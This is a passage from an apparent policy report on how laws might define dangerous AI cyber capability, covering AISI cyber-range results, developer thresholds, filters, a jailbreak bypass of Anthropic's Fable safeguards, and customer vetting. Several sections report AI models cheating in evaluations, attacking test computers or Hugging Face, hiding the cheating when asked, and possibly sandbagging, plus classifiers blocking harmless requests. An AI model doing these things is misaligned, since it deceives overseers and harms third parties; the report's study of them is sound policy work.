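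A cyber range is a simulated network for the model to attack. AISI's range The Last Ones has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10. By July the best result was 7 of 10, and Kimi K3 had finished it in 1 of 10.

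AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an industrial control system, so it is more relevant to power stations and waterworks. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers it had to get through before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure revealed little about its skill with controllers. The newer version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This shows that an AI agent can get through at least one simulated plant without human guidance. But the agent started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and an attack on a real plant may require inside information.

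### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and Britain's NCSC helped review the design. The range has separate sections for office work, administration and research, each with its own system of accounts. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that automatically blocks suspicious programs. Unlike the earlier ranges, it contains no planted route for the attacker.

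The models started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. AISI asked them to recover the scrambled form of the research section's main administrator password, without telling them how. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

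AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the router's settings gave them more access at the start than intended. AISI also turned off one of Windows' password protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and nobody watched for intruders or tried to throw them out. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

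These gaps matter less for some of the targets that worry lawmakers. A large electricity company may have people watching its network all night, but a small water utility probably does not. Haigh also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Success on an undefended range is therefore weak evidence that a model could break into a well-defended company, but somewhat better evidence that it could break into a neglected one. Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment, however, which limits the comparison in both cases.

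AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. To measure that, an evaluator would have to give similar groups of people the same target, let only some of the groups use the model, and compare the results. Several of the legal definitions depend on this kind of help, and a test in which the AI works alone on a range can only suggest how much it might help a person.

### The companies' own thresholds

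AI developers already use test results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The table compares four developers' cyber thresholds, as reproduced in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do | Compared with what |
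|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Nothing stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Nothing stated |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | An attacker without generative AI |
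| Amazon | Let a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | "other publicly available research or tools" |
| Anthropic | No threshold as of July 2026 | Not applicable |

Anthropic's earlier policy described dangerous cyber abilities but said the exact threshold was not yet clear, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues point to the effect in April. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones but triggered no formal procedure at Anthropic. Anthropic still kept Mythos from the general public, so a company can act without a threshold, but outsiders cannot tell in advance when it will.

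Only OpenAI's wording mainly describes what the model does, and even that wording doesn't include a score. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level in September, the first model it has put there, after considering benchmarks and the experts' assessments. The Zero Energy results fit that decision quite well, since the models received only a goal and worked out new techniques to reach it. But a rival could reasonably dispute whether a network with no defenders was a "hardened target", and the framework would not settle the question.

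Google DeepMind's threshold requires an estimate of harm as well as a test result, so a model could be rated High under OpenAI's framework and still fall below DeepMind's threshold. Amazon's requires a comparison with what is publicly available at the time. None of the four mentions critical infrastructure by name, but Microsoft's framework does, as does the one from Magic, a smaller developer. One of Magic's conditions is that a malicious but talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing, would have a substantial chance of "breaking critical infrastructure".

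Legislators could not simply copy most of these texts into a statute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" with no way to measure them. A developer that makes few measurable commitments has little to violate, which already matters in California, where SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to follow its own framework.

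### From ability to expected harm

To compare thresholds written in such different terms, Anterola and colleagues convert them into expected harm per year. For each kind of attack, they use the formula:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The model's contribution is the difference between the result with the model and the result without it.

Suppose criminals make 400 attempts a year to shut down water utilities, and each success costs $50 million. If 1% of attempts succeed, there are 4 successful attacks a year, costing $200 million. If a new assistant raises the success rate to 1.5%, there are 6, costing $300 million. The assistant adds $100 million of expected harm a year, even though more than 98% of attempts still fail. If it also leads more people to try, and attempts rise to 600 a year, 9 will succeed and the added harm will be $250 million.

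An attack succeeds only if every step in a chain works. If an intruder has a 30% chance of getting in by a deceptive e-mail and a separate 20% chance of getting in through a software flaw, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. If the attack then requires four more steps, each with a 50% chance, the chance of completing it is 0.44 × 0.5^4, or about 2.8%. An assistant that raised the chance at each of those four steps to 60% would raise the overall chance to 5.7%. Modest improvements at several steps can therefore double the number of successful attacks, and a test of any single skill would miss this effect.

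Anterola and colleagues then multiply the result by a factor for how widely the model is available. The factor is 1 for public access through the internet, lower for access limited to vetted customers, and can be higher for open weights. For a model like Mythos Preview with public access, they estimate about $68 billion of added harm a year. That figure starts from an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion, which could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the other inputs are mostly the team's own assumptions. The calculation also leaves out any help the model gives defenders. About 73% of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they believe defensive AI is most mature. Even if defenders offset all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain.

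The paper relies on only one conclusion, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion a year in expected harm. It borrows the $1 billion from SB 53 as a rough reference and acknowledges that the law applies this figure to a single incident. Applied to a yearly total, the limit is very easy to exceed. If cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, an assistant would cross the line by raising that cost 0.2%. Better phishing e-mails might be enough, and any assistant that writes good letters can help with those. An expected-harm rule meant to protect critical infrastructure should therefore count only attacks on infrastructure, or it will cover ordinary writing assistants because they can be used for fraud.

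Such a rule would need figures that few people have. In the water example, if the assistant's true success rate is between 1.2% and 2%, the added harm is between $40 million and $200 million. The number of attempts is also uncertain, because victims do not notice or report all of them.

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, accept that such uncertainty will remain and suggest a way to work with it. They criticise many existing thresholds for relying only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with little connection to evidence about real attacks. They propose using a Bayesian network instead, a diagram in which each link shows how one quantity changes the probability of another. Analysts can combine test scores, crime figures and expert opinion in the network and update it when new evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues apply the method to phishing.

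A small network for the water example would link three quantities: whether the assistant really helps intruders, whether it passes a range, and how many attacks succeed. Suppose analysts begin with a 30% belief that the assistant raises the success rate from 1% to 1.5%, and a 70% belief that it makes no difference. The expected added harm is then 30% of $100 million, or $30 million a year. They also judge that a model that helps would pass the range 80% of the time, and one that does not help would pass 10% of the time. If the assistant passes, their belief that it helps should rise to:

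(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.77

The expected added harm rises to about $77 million. If the assistant fails, the same calculation gives a belief of about 9% and an added harm of about $9 million.

This is a good way to decide how much a test should change an official's mind. It is harder to defend in court, because the starting belief of 30% is a judgement, and a developer's expert could start from 5%. After the same test result, that expert would estimate the chance at about 30% and the added harm at $30 million. A statute with a $50 million limit would therefore cover the assistant if the starting belief were 30%, but exempt it if the starting belief were 5%.

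Perhaps for this reason, Anterola and colleagues base their own minimum threshold on whether a model can complete The Last Ones from start to finish, not on dollars. Models that can would need stronger safeguards, with higher levels for finding vulnerabilities and for breaking into hardened targets. The budget would be 100 million tokens, and the evaluators would fix the number of attempts and the software in advance. To stop one lucky run from deciding the matter, the rule applies only if the lower end of the 95% range for the success rate is above zero. But with the method they use, the lower end is above zero whenever a model has succeeded at least once. For one success in ten it is about 0.3%, so Kimi K3 would have met the test. A single success may well be enough, since hardly any model will get through 32 steps by luck, but then the rule could simply require one success.

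### When 22 of 40 tasks is not more than half

Suppose a statute applied to any model able to solve at least 50% of a defined class of hacking tasks, and a model solved 22 of the 40 tasks in the official test. Its score is 55%, but another 40 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a different score. The usual approximation for the 95% range is:

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 40) = 0.55 ± 0.15

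The model's true success rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%, so the test does not show whether it is above the threshold. By this method, any result from 15 to 25 solved tasks would be inconclusive. Narrowing the range to five percentage points either side would require about 380 tasks, far more than evaluators usually have (ExploitBench has 41).

Legislators can deal with this uncertainty by deciding who has the burden of proof. The range for the model with 22 successes runs from 40% to 70%, so the law would not cover it if the government had to show that it is above 50%, but would if the developer had to show that it is below 50%. The statute could also make the score on a fixed set of tasks decisive in itself, as a driving test does. The result would then be certain, but somewhat arbitrary for models near the line. On AISI's expert-level puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored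 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. A line at 70% would have triggered stricter duties only for GPT-5.5, although Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones.

Expensive tests make the problem worse because evaluators can run them only a few times. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts at Cooling Tower are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even a model that failed all ten attempts could have a success rate of up to about 30%, so failure is weak evidence that a model is safe. The 12 successes in 12 attempts at Zero Energy are much more informative because they imply a true rate of at least about 74% under that test's conditions.

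All these ranges are valid only if the tasks are a fair sample of the abilities that matter. Every ExploitBench task concerns the same browser component, so adding more tasks like these would not show whether a model could attack a pump controller.

### What can move a score

A model's score depends heavily on how many tokens the evaluator lets it use. AISI often measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the estimate for the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget rose from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do. A legal test should therefore allow at least as many tokens as a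 criminal could afford. This requirement is not demanding, since a typical success on Zero Energy costs $168.

AISI found that newer models gain more from a large testing budget than older models do, so testing with a small one makes progress look slower than it is. A regulator who kept the same small budget for years, to be fair to every developer, would underestimate the newest models most.

Test results also depend on the evaluators' tools and effort. Getting the best performance out of a model, which evaluators call elicitation, can involve better instructions, a better harness or extra training. AISI did not tune its tests to the open-weight models when it compared them with closed ones, so it may slightly underestimate them, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A model can also change while keeping its name.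 A newer version of Mythos Preview had twice as many successes on The Last Ones as the earlier version, and a law that required only one test per named model would have missed the change.

A model can also get a high score by cheating, which overstates the skill the test is supposed to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that ran the test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, also to cheat. Models often did not admit to cheating when AISI asked them, so its staff read the records of the runs before publishing results. A model that breaks into the examiner's computer has still demonstrated a different kind of offensive ability, and a statute would need a rule for that case.

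If a high score triggered a licence requirement, developers would have a reason to keep scores low. A developer could test with a small budget and a poor harness, or even train the model to do badly on tasks that look like the official test. A model might also underperform deliberately without its developer intending it, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has tested ten methods for detecting this. Regulators could reduce the risk of misleadingly low scores by running the tests themselves with full access to the model and by keeping some tasks secret.

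Finally, tests become saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly everything in them and their scores no longer distinguish those models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite every time, even with the small budget. ExploitBench could still distinguish the leading models in July, but a model had a perfect score by September. Zero Energy was supposed to take longer to saturate. A saturated test can still serve as a fixed legal line, since a model that solves everything is clearly above it. But in time every good coding assistant may be above it too, and officials will need a harder test to find the few models that deserve more attention. A statute that named a particular test would probably be out of date before the first case reached a court. It would be safer for the statute to describe the ability and leave the choice of test to somebody who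 can change it quickly.

### Dangerous compared with what?

An absolute threshold applies to any model that can do a certain thing, such as break into a hardened network, regardless of what other models can do. OpenAI's cyber thresholds are absolute. Amazon's framework uses a relative threshold, which applies only if the model adds enough to what attackers already have.

The relative approach makes sense because restricting one model does little if attackers can use another, as Stamos argued about Fable and Mythos. An absolute threshold doesn't take those alternatives into account. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones, and Moonshot was about to publish Kimi K3's weights. A law that set its threshold at completing that range would still have restricted the next company whose model did so.

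But a relative threshold rises as publicly available tools improve. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder. An ability that only one company has in January may therefore be part of the public baseline by August. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models with abilities like those shown on Zero Energy may appear in 2027.

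In the water example, yearly harm could triple without any new model meeting the law's threshold. Suppose the law covers a model only if it raises attackers' success rate by at least half a percentage point above what free tools allow. Attackers using free tools succeed in 1% of attempts. The first new model raises that to 1.4%, an increase of 0.4 points, so the law does not apply. Some months later, free models also reach 1.4%, and the next new model raises the rate to 1.8%, again by only 0.4 points. After five such rounds, the success rate is 3%. With 400 attempts a year, successful attacks have risen from 4 to 12, and yearly harm from $200 million to $600 million.

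Competition can speed up the drift because several companies' frameworks measure risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this practice could weaken standards across the industry over time. The state laws partly prevent this by leaving other foundation models out of the comparison.

A law can stop the drift by comparing every model with the tools available on a fixed date. OpenAI already does this in its threshold for biological weapons, which uses 2021 as the baseline. In the water example, the increases would then add up, and a half-point threshold would cover the second model, which gives 1.8% against the original 1%. But the threshold would eventually cover nearly every capable assistant, including those that add nothing to what an attacker can download for free.

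The right comparison probably depends on what the law requires of a model that exceeds the threshold. For testing and incident reports, a fixed baseline seems better, because officials need to know about a dangerous ability even when several companies' models already have it. Keeping a model from the public, however, protects a water utility only if attackers cannot easily get the same help elsewhere. For that decision, officials should compare the model with the tools available at the time, and they would have to repeat the comparison every few months.

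## Should the law regulate the model or the access to it?

AISI turned off the models' safeguards before it ran Zero Energy, so its results show what the models can do, which can be far more than an ordinary customer can get from them. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products, a public assistant that blocks requests for help with hacking and a security tool that answers many of them. A law that covers models based on their abilities has to specify which version an examiner should test.

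### One model, two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 as a public assistant but gave Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, a programme it had started in April to let them fix flaws before attackers had equally good models. The two cost the same, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they share one underlying model and have different names because their safeguards differ.

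In Anthropic's tests, the safeguards kept Fable from making any progress on writing exploits or on the other stages of an attack. The company described Mythos as better at such work than any other model. A capability threshold would therefore cover Mythos, but it would cover Fable only if the examiner tested it without its safeguards. The latest versions, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes as a single model, raise the same problem.

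### How the filters work

Anthropic trains Fable to refuse dangerous requests, analyses past use for signs of misuse, and filters requests and answers with smaller AI models called safety classifiers. If a classifier detects what looks like hacking, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of Fable, and the user gets a notice. At first, users got no notice when the filter flagged their requests as possible distillation, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made those blocks visible two days after the launch.

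Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that block requests to build a chain of exploits, which are clearly harmful, and requests to find vulnerabilities, which are ambiguous because a defender might make them too. The classifiers also block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

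Such caution can block many harmless requests, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a provider receives a million requests about code a day, of which 100 come from attackers. On a lenient setting, the classifier blocks 90 of the 100 and 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 harmless requests. On a strict setting, it blocks 99 of the 100 and 5% of the rest, or about 50,000. The strict setting stops nine more of the attackers' requests but blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. That may be justified if one of the nine concerned a hospital's network, and the weaker model does at least answer the 40,000.

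Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions triggered the safeguards. That average includes people who only want help with letters, so programmers and security staff probably triggered them far more often. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* describes a user of Fable 5.1 whose simple request to log in to a cloud server went to Opus as a high-risk activity, although Fable itself had set up the account. Users of Anthropic's older models had similar problems. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes a refusal in April after a question about new configuration options in Git, a tool for tracking changes in code. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports high refusal rates for defenders across the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

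The filters have since become more precise. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). But Fable still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, so professional testers cannot use it for the main part of their job.

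It is harder to judge how well the filters resist a determined attacker. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, and did not find one. The UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks no developer can rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch the attacker first. It needs to catch people as well as block requests because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

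### The bypass that Amazon found

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and hosts its models, had found a way past Fable's filters. The two sides disagreed sharply about how serious the bypass was.

US officials described a serious flaw. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the workaround enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source told Fox Business that Anthropic had dismissed the government's first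 warnings. Someone close to the company denied this and said that the first call included no details, only a request to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes.

Anthropic says the technique got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. In the company's view, the bypass unlocked only abilities within the safety margin, not those that set Mythos apart.

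Government testers at CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That verdict concerns the safeguards in general, not what Amazon obtained. On what Amazon obtained, the evidence still favours Anthropic, because the company named models that could do the same work and others can repeat the comparison. Hendrix also mentions independent researchers who studied Amazon's findings and concluded that the bypass did not produce working attack code. The officials' reported statements do not identify anything that only Fable could have supplied. The officials did have one reasonable worry, that a technique which got past the edge of the filter might get further with more effort, and on 12 June nobody could rule this out.

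Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which makes the assistant somewhat less useful to the public.

### Grading a jailbreak

When the dispute began, companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

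- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort someone needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else can obtain the technique.

Amazon's bypass would score low for capability gain on Anthropic's account, but high for both gain and breadth on the officials' account. The scale would not have settled the disagreement, but both sides would have known from it to test whether Fable with the bypass could do anything that models already on the market could not.

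A statute could not adopt the scale as it stands, because the proposal does not yet specify how to combine the four scores or who should assign them. The scores can also change while the jailbreak stays the same. Discoverability jumps when somebody posts the technique online, and capability gain, a relative measure, falls as free models improve. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. The company promises to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms such a case, but a regulator would presumably want a duty to act before the attack starts.

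### The model, the product and the customer

A law could regulate the bare model, the product as the developer deploys it, or the customer who uses it. Senator Warner's bill comes closest to regulating the bare model, since it covers models that "could be modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities. Fable and Mythos would have the same status under such a rule, however good Fable's filters were.

Regulating the bare model makes sense for duties that concern the weights or the developer's internal use of them, such as guarding against theft or isolating a test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test with some safeguards turned off. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the attack. A law that covered only products would not have applied to that test. But if the law bans the public release of any model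 that crosses the line, a rule for the bare model withholds an assistant from everyone because of abilities that its filters keep from nearly all users. Anthropic says that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback, and that Fable performs as well as Mythos in them. The public would lose the use of Fable for this work under such a ban.

A rule for products would allow Fable but keep Mythos off general sale. Stamos wants something similar, with written safety rules enforced only against the ability to create complete, usable exploit chains. OpenAI already works this way. It rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability and still released it broadly in September, after strengthening its protections. Under a law on products, whether that release was legal would have depended on how well the protections worked, while a law that kept every Critical model from the public would have forbidden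 it regardless.

A product can have different safeguards for different people. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra so that it can refuse more when a user's account carries a high-risk flag. Approved security customers get fewer refusals, but only when they turn on a setting that is off by default in OpenAI's coding app. The same person may therefore use the same model under two sets of safeguards on the same day. An official who certified Astra would have to specify which set of safeguards the certificate covered, and that depends on who the customer is.

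### Vetting the customer

In April 2026 OpenAI began to rely less on restricting what its models do and more on verifying users of their most sensitive abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Its programme, Daybreak, now has two tiers. Anthropic introduced three tiers for its own programme in October, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

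| Tier | Who may apply | Work it is for | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Assessing vulnerabilities, malware analysis, incident response | Identity check; individuals also need a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Stronger verification and access controls |
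| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Much the same as Daybreak Blue | Photo identification or business registration |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Much the same as Daybreak Red | Background checks and evidence of professional testing |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review together with the US government |

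A water utility does not qualify for the top tier just because it operates critical infrastructure. Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most such operators and aims to decide applications for it in two days. Anthropic forbids physical damage even in the top tier, so a tester may show that an intruder could reach the turbines but may not damage them.

The most capable tools have further limits. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped OpenAI's researchers write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI released the model in November to selected Daybreak Red customers. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* lists approved network addresses and special oversight for critical infrastructure among its safeguards. OpenAI also trained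 the model to stay within the scope its users set. In a test, it did so 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor.

These programmes are better at establishing who a customer is than whether the customer has permission to attack a given system. Anthropic asks an in-house testing team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand, but its published rules do not require the team to submit each approval. A dishonest employee of a genuine security firm could therefore pass every check and then attack someone else's network.

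Logs help with this because they let the provider review past requests. Anthropic keeps traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days, with exemptions for some customers. The company says it needs these records to find attacks spread over many requests that may each look harmless. But each provider has only its own logs. The Monterrey intruder divided the work between Claude and a GPT model, so neither company had the full record.

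A provider can also sell a model's output without letting the customer talk to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model. The company's Claude Security service runs Mythos over a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but gives the customer no way to ask for an exploit. Such a service would suit a small utility with no security staff. But a list of unknown flaws is useful to an attacker too. Anthropic says the service is for code that the customer owns, but a provider may struggle to tell whether someone scanning a copy of an open-source program means to repair it.

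### Models that anyone can download

All these controls work only if a company runs the model on its own servers, so nobody can vet or monitor people who have downloaded an open-weight model.

Access rules for closed models therefore work only while those models are clearly better. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. The Stimson Center cites researcher Nathan Lambert's longer figure of six to nine months, but that is for open models in general. The gap also varies by test. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones only three months after Mythos Preview, but it never wrote a complete browser exploit on ExploitBench, while the best closed models often did.

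Stamos concludes that regulating the core models will not be useful because open weights are spreading. In June he pointed to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released that week, which was nearly as good as Opus 4.8 at many coding tasks, and he expected such models to be well past Mythos within a year. His argument is strong against permanent restrictions but weaker against temporary ones, because a few months can matter to defenders who use them. If each water utility updates its control software once a year, on dates spread evenly through the year, a third will have installed a fix four months after it becomes available, and 58% after seven. The rest will still be exposed when a free model can find the same flaw.

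Restricting access may also lengthen the delay. Anthropic says other developers train models on Claude's answers on an industrial scale, and that this can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards. According to Help Net Security, the company reported that its protections in Fable 5.2 cut the data such developers collected by 90% to 99%.

A legislature could treat publishing a model's weights as selling an unfiltered product to everyone. This would be consistent, since vetting Mythos customers achieves little if another company may give away an equally capable model. But such a law would bind mainly domestic developers, and the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The Stimson Center adds that open models are cheap to adapt, can run privately and are important to scientists and poorer countries. Americans might lose those benefits while attackers kept downloading the foreign models.

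### When legal status depends on a filter

The best argument for regulating access is that attackers and defenders differ mainly in whether they are authorised. A provider can at least ask a customer for a business registration, evidence of past work and a promise to test only with permission, while the public can keep an assistant that drafts letters and debugs code.

But if a product is legal only because of its safeguards, it can become illegal when someone finds a new way to phrase a request, even though its developer has changed nothing. A strict rule could also reward carelessness. Stamos says that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had no filter like the one Amazon got past, so their developers could not have had the same failure. To avoid punishing the more careful company, a statute would have to assess what each model can do without safeguards, and require safeguards for every model above a set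 level of capability. A capable model with no filter would then be in a worse legal position than one with an imperfect filter.

Vetting also gives a few companies considerable power over who can defend themselves with the best tools. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a customer's access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user complains of losing approved access through a fault at the company and then failing the new identity check. This account is unconfirmed, but a hospital's security team in the same position would have no obvious place to appeal. The Stimson Center accepts that temporary restrictions may have been right for Mythos, but it worries mainly that limiting access concentrates power and draws attention and money away from stronger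 defences. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027. A law that made companies vet their customers could at least require them to give reasons for a refusal and let an outside body review it.

When the US regulator grounds a Boeing aircraft, Stamos told Hendrix, the company knows why and what it must do to get the aircraft flying again. A statute could provide similar clarity when an AI assistant's safeguards fail by basing the response to a jailbreak on its severity. After a minor bypass, the assistant would stay on the market while the developer fixed the flaw by a deadline. A universal jailbreak that let anyone produce complete exploits would trigger a suspension of public access until the repair passed a test. Access to open weights cannot be suspended once they are published, so any decision about them has to come before then.

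## What did earlier controls on dual-use technology achieve?

Governments have previously tried to control technology that is useful to almost everyone, dangerous if misused and impossible to recall once it has spread. The United States restricted exports of encryption for decades. About forty governments agreed in 2013 to license exports of certain hacking tools, and American officials have regulated work with dangerous pathogens since the 1990s. These rules defined what they covered by a number, a function, a name or the expected result of an experiment, so they offer some evidence about how similar definitions might work for AI.

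### How a control list works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of dual-use items, and the State Department keeps a separate list of munitions. Each entry on the Commerce list has a code, such as 4D004, in which the 4 stands for computers and the D for software. Other codes use A for equipment or E for "technology", the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. An exporter finds the entry that fits the product and then checks whether it requires a licence for the country of destination. Exporters can usually ship unlisted items without a licence, except to embargoed countries or for forbidden customers and uses.

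The simplest entries list physical properties. BIS's entry 2A226, for example, covers valves with a nominal size of at least 5 mm and a bellows seal, made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain alloys. A manufacturer can check a valve against these criteria without asking how the buyer will use it. The training-compute thresholds in AI laws work the same way.

Other entries use the phrase "specially designed", which has had a formal definition since October 2013. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) describe its structure as "catch and release". The catch covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or function in the entry. It also covers parts, accessories and software for use in or with a listed product. Six releases exclude some of those parts and software. One excludes screws and bolts, regardless of the product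 they are used in. Another excludes a part that is also used in an uncontrolled product already in production, even if the part was first made for a military aircraft. A third excludes parts and software developed for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind, but only if documents from the time of development prove it.

BIS uses a garage-door opener to illustrate the catch. One entry covers devices specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage-door opener sends a coded signal that could, in principle, do this, but with its short range and simple coding, it lacks the properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled function. A device with a longer range and signals specific to blasting caps would have those properties.

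Catch-all clauses cover items that nobody thought to list. Some are entries in the list itself, such as the one for any unnamed part specially designed for military aircraft. Others depend on how an item will be used. For example, an exporter who knows that a buyer wants an unlisted item for a chemical weapon needs a licence to export it. The government can also write to a single company to require a licence for a named item, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

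Licence exceptions let an exporter ship a listed item without applying for a licence, under stated conditions that often concern the customer. For some encryption and hacking items, BIS classes a foreign government's clean-water service as a "less sensitive" customer and its police and intelligence agencies as "more sensitive".

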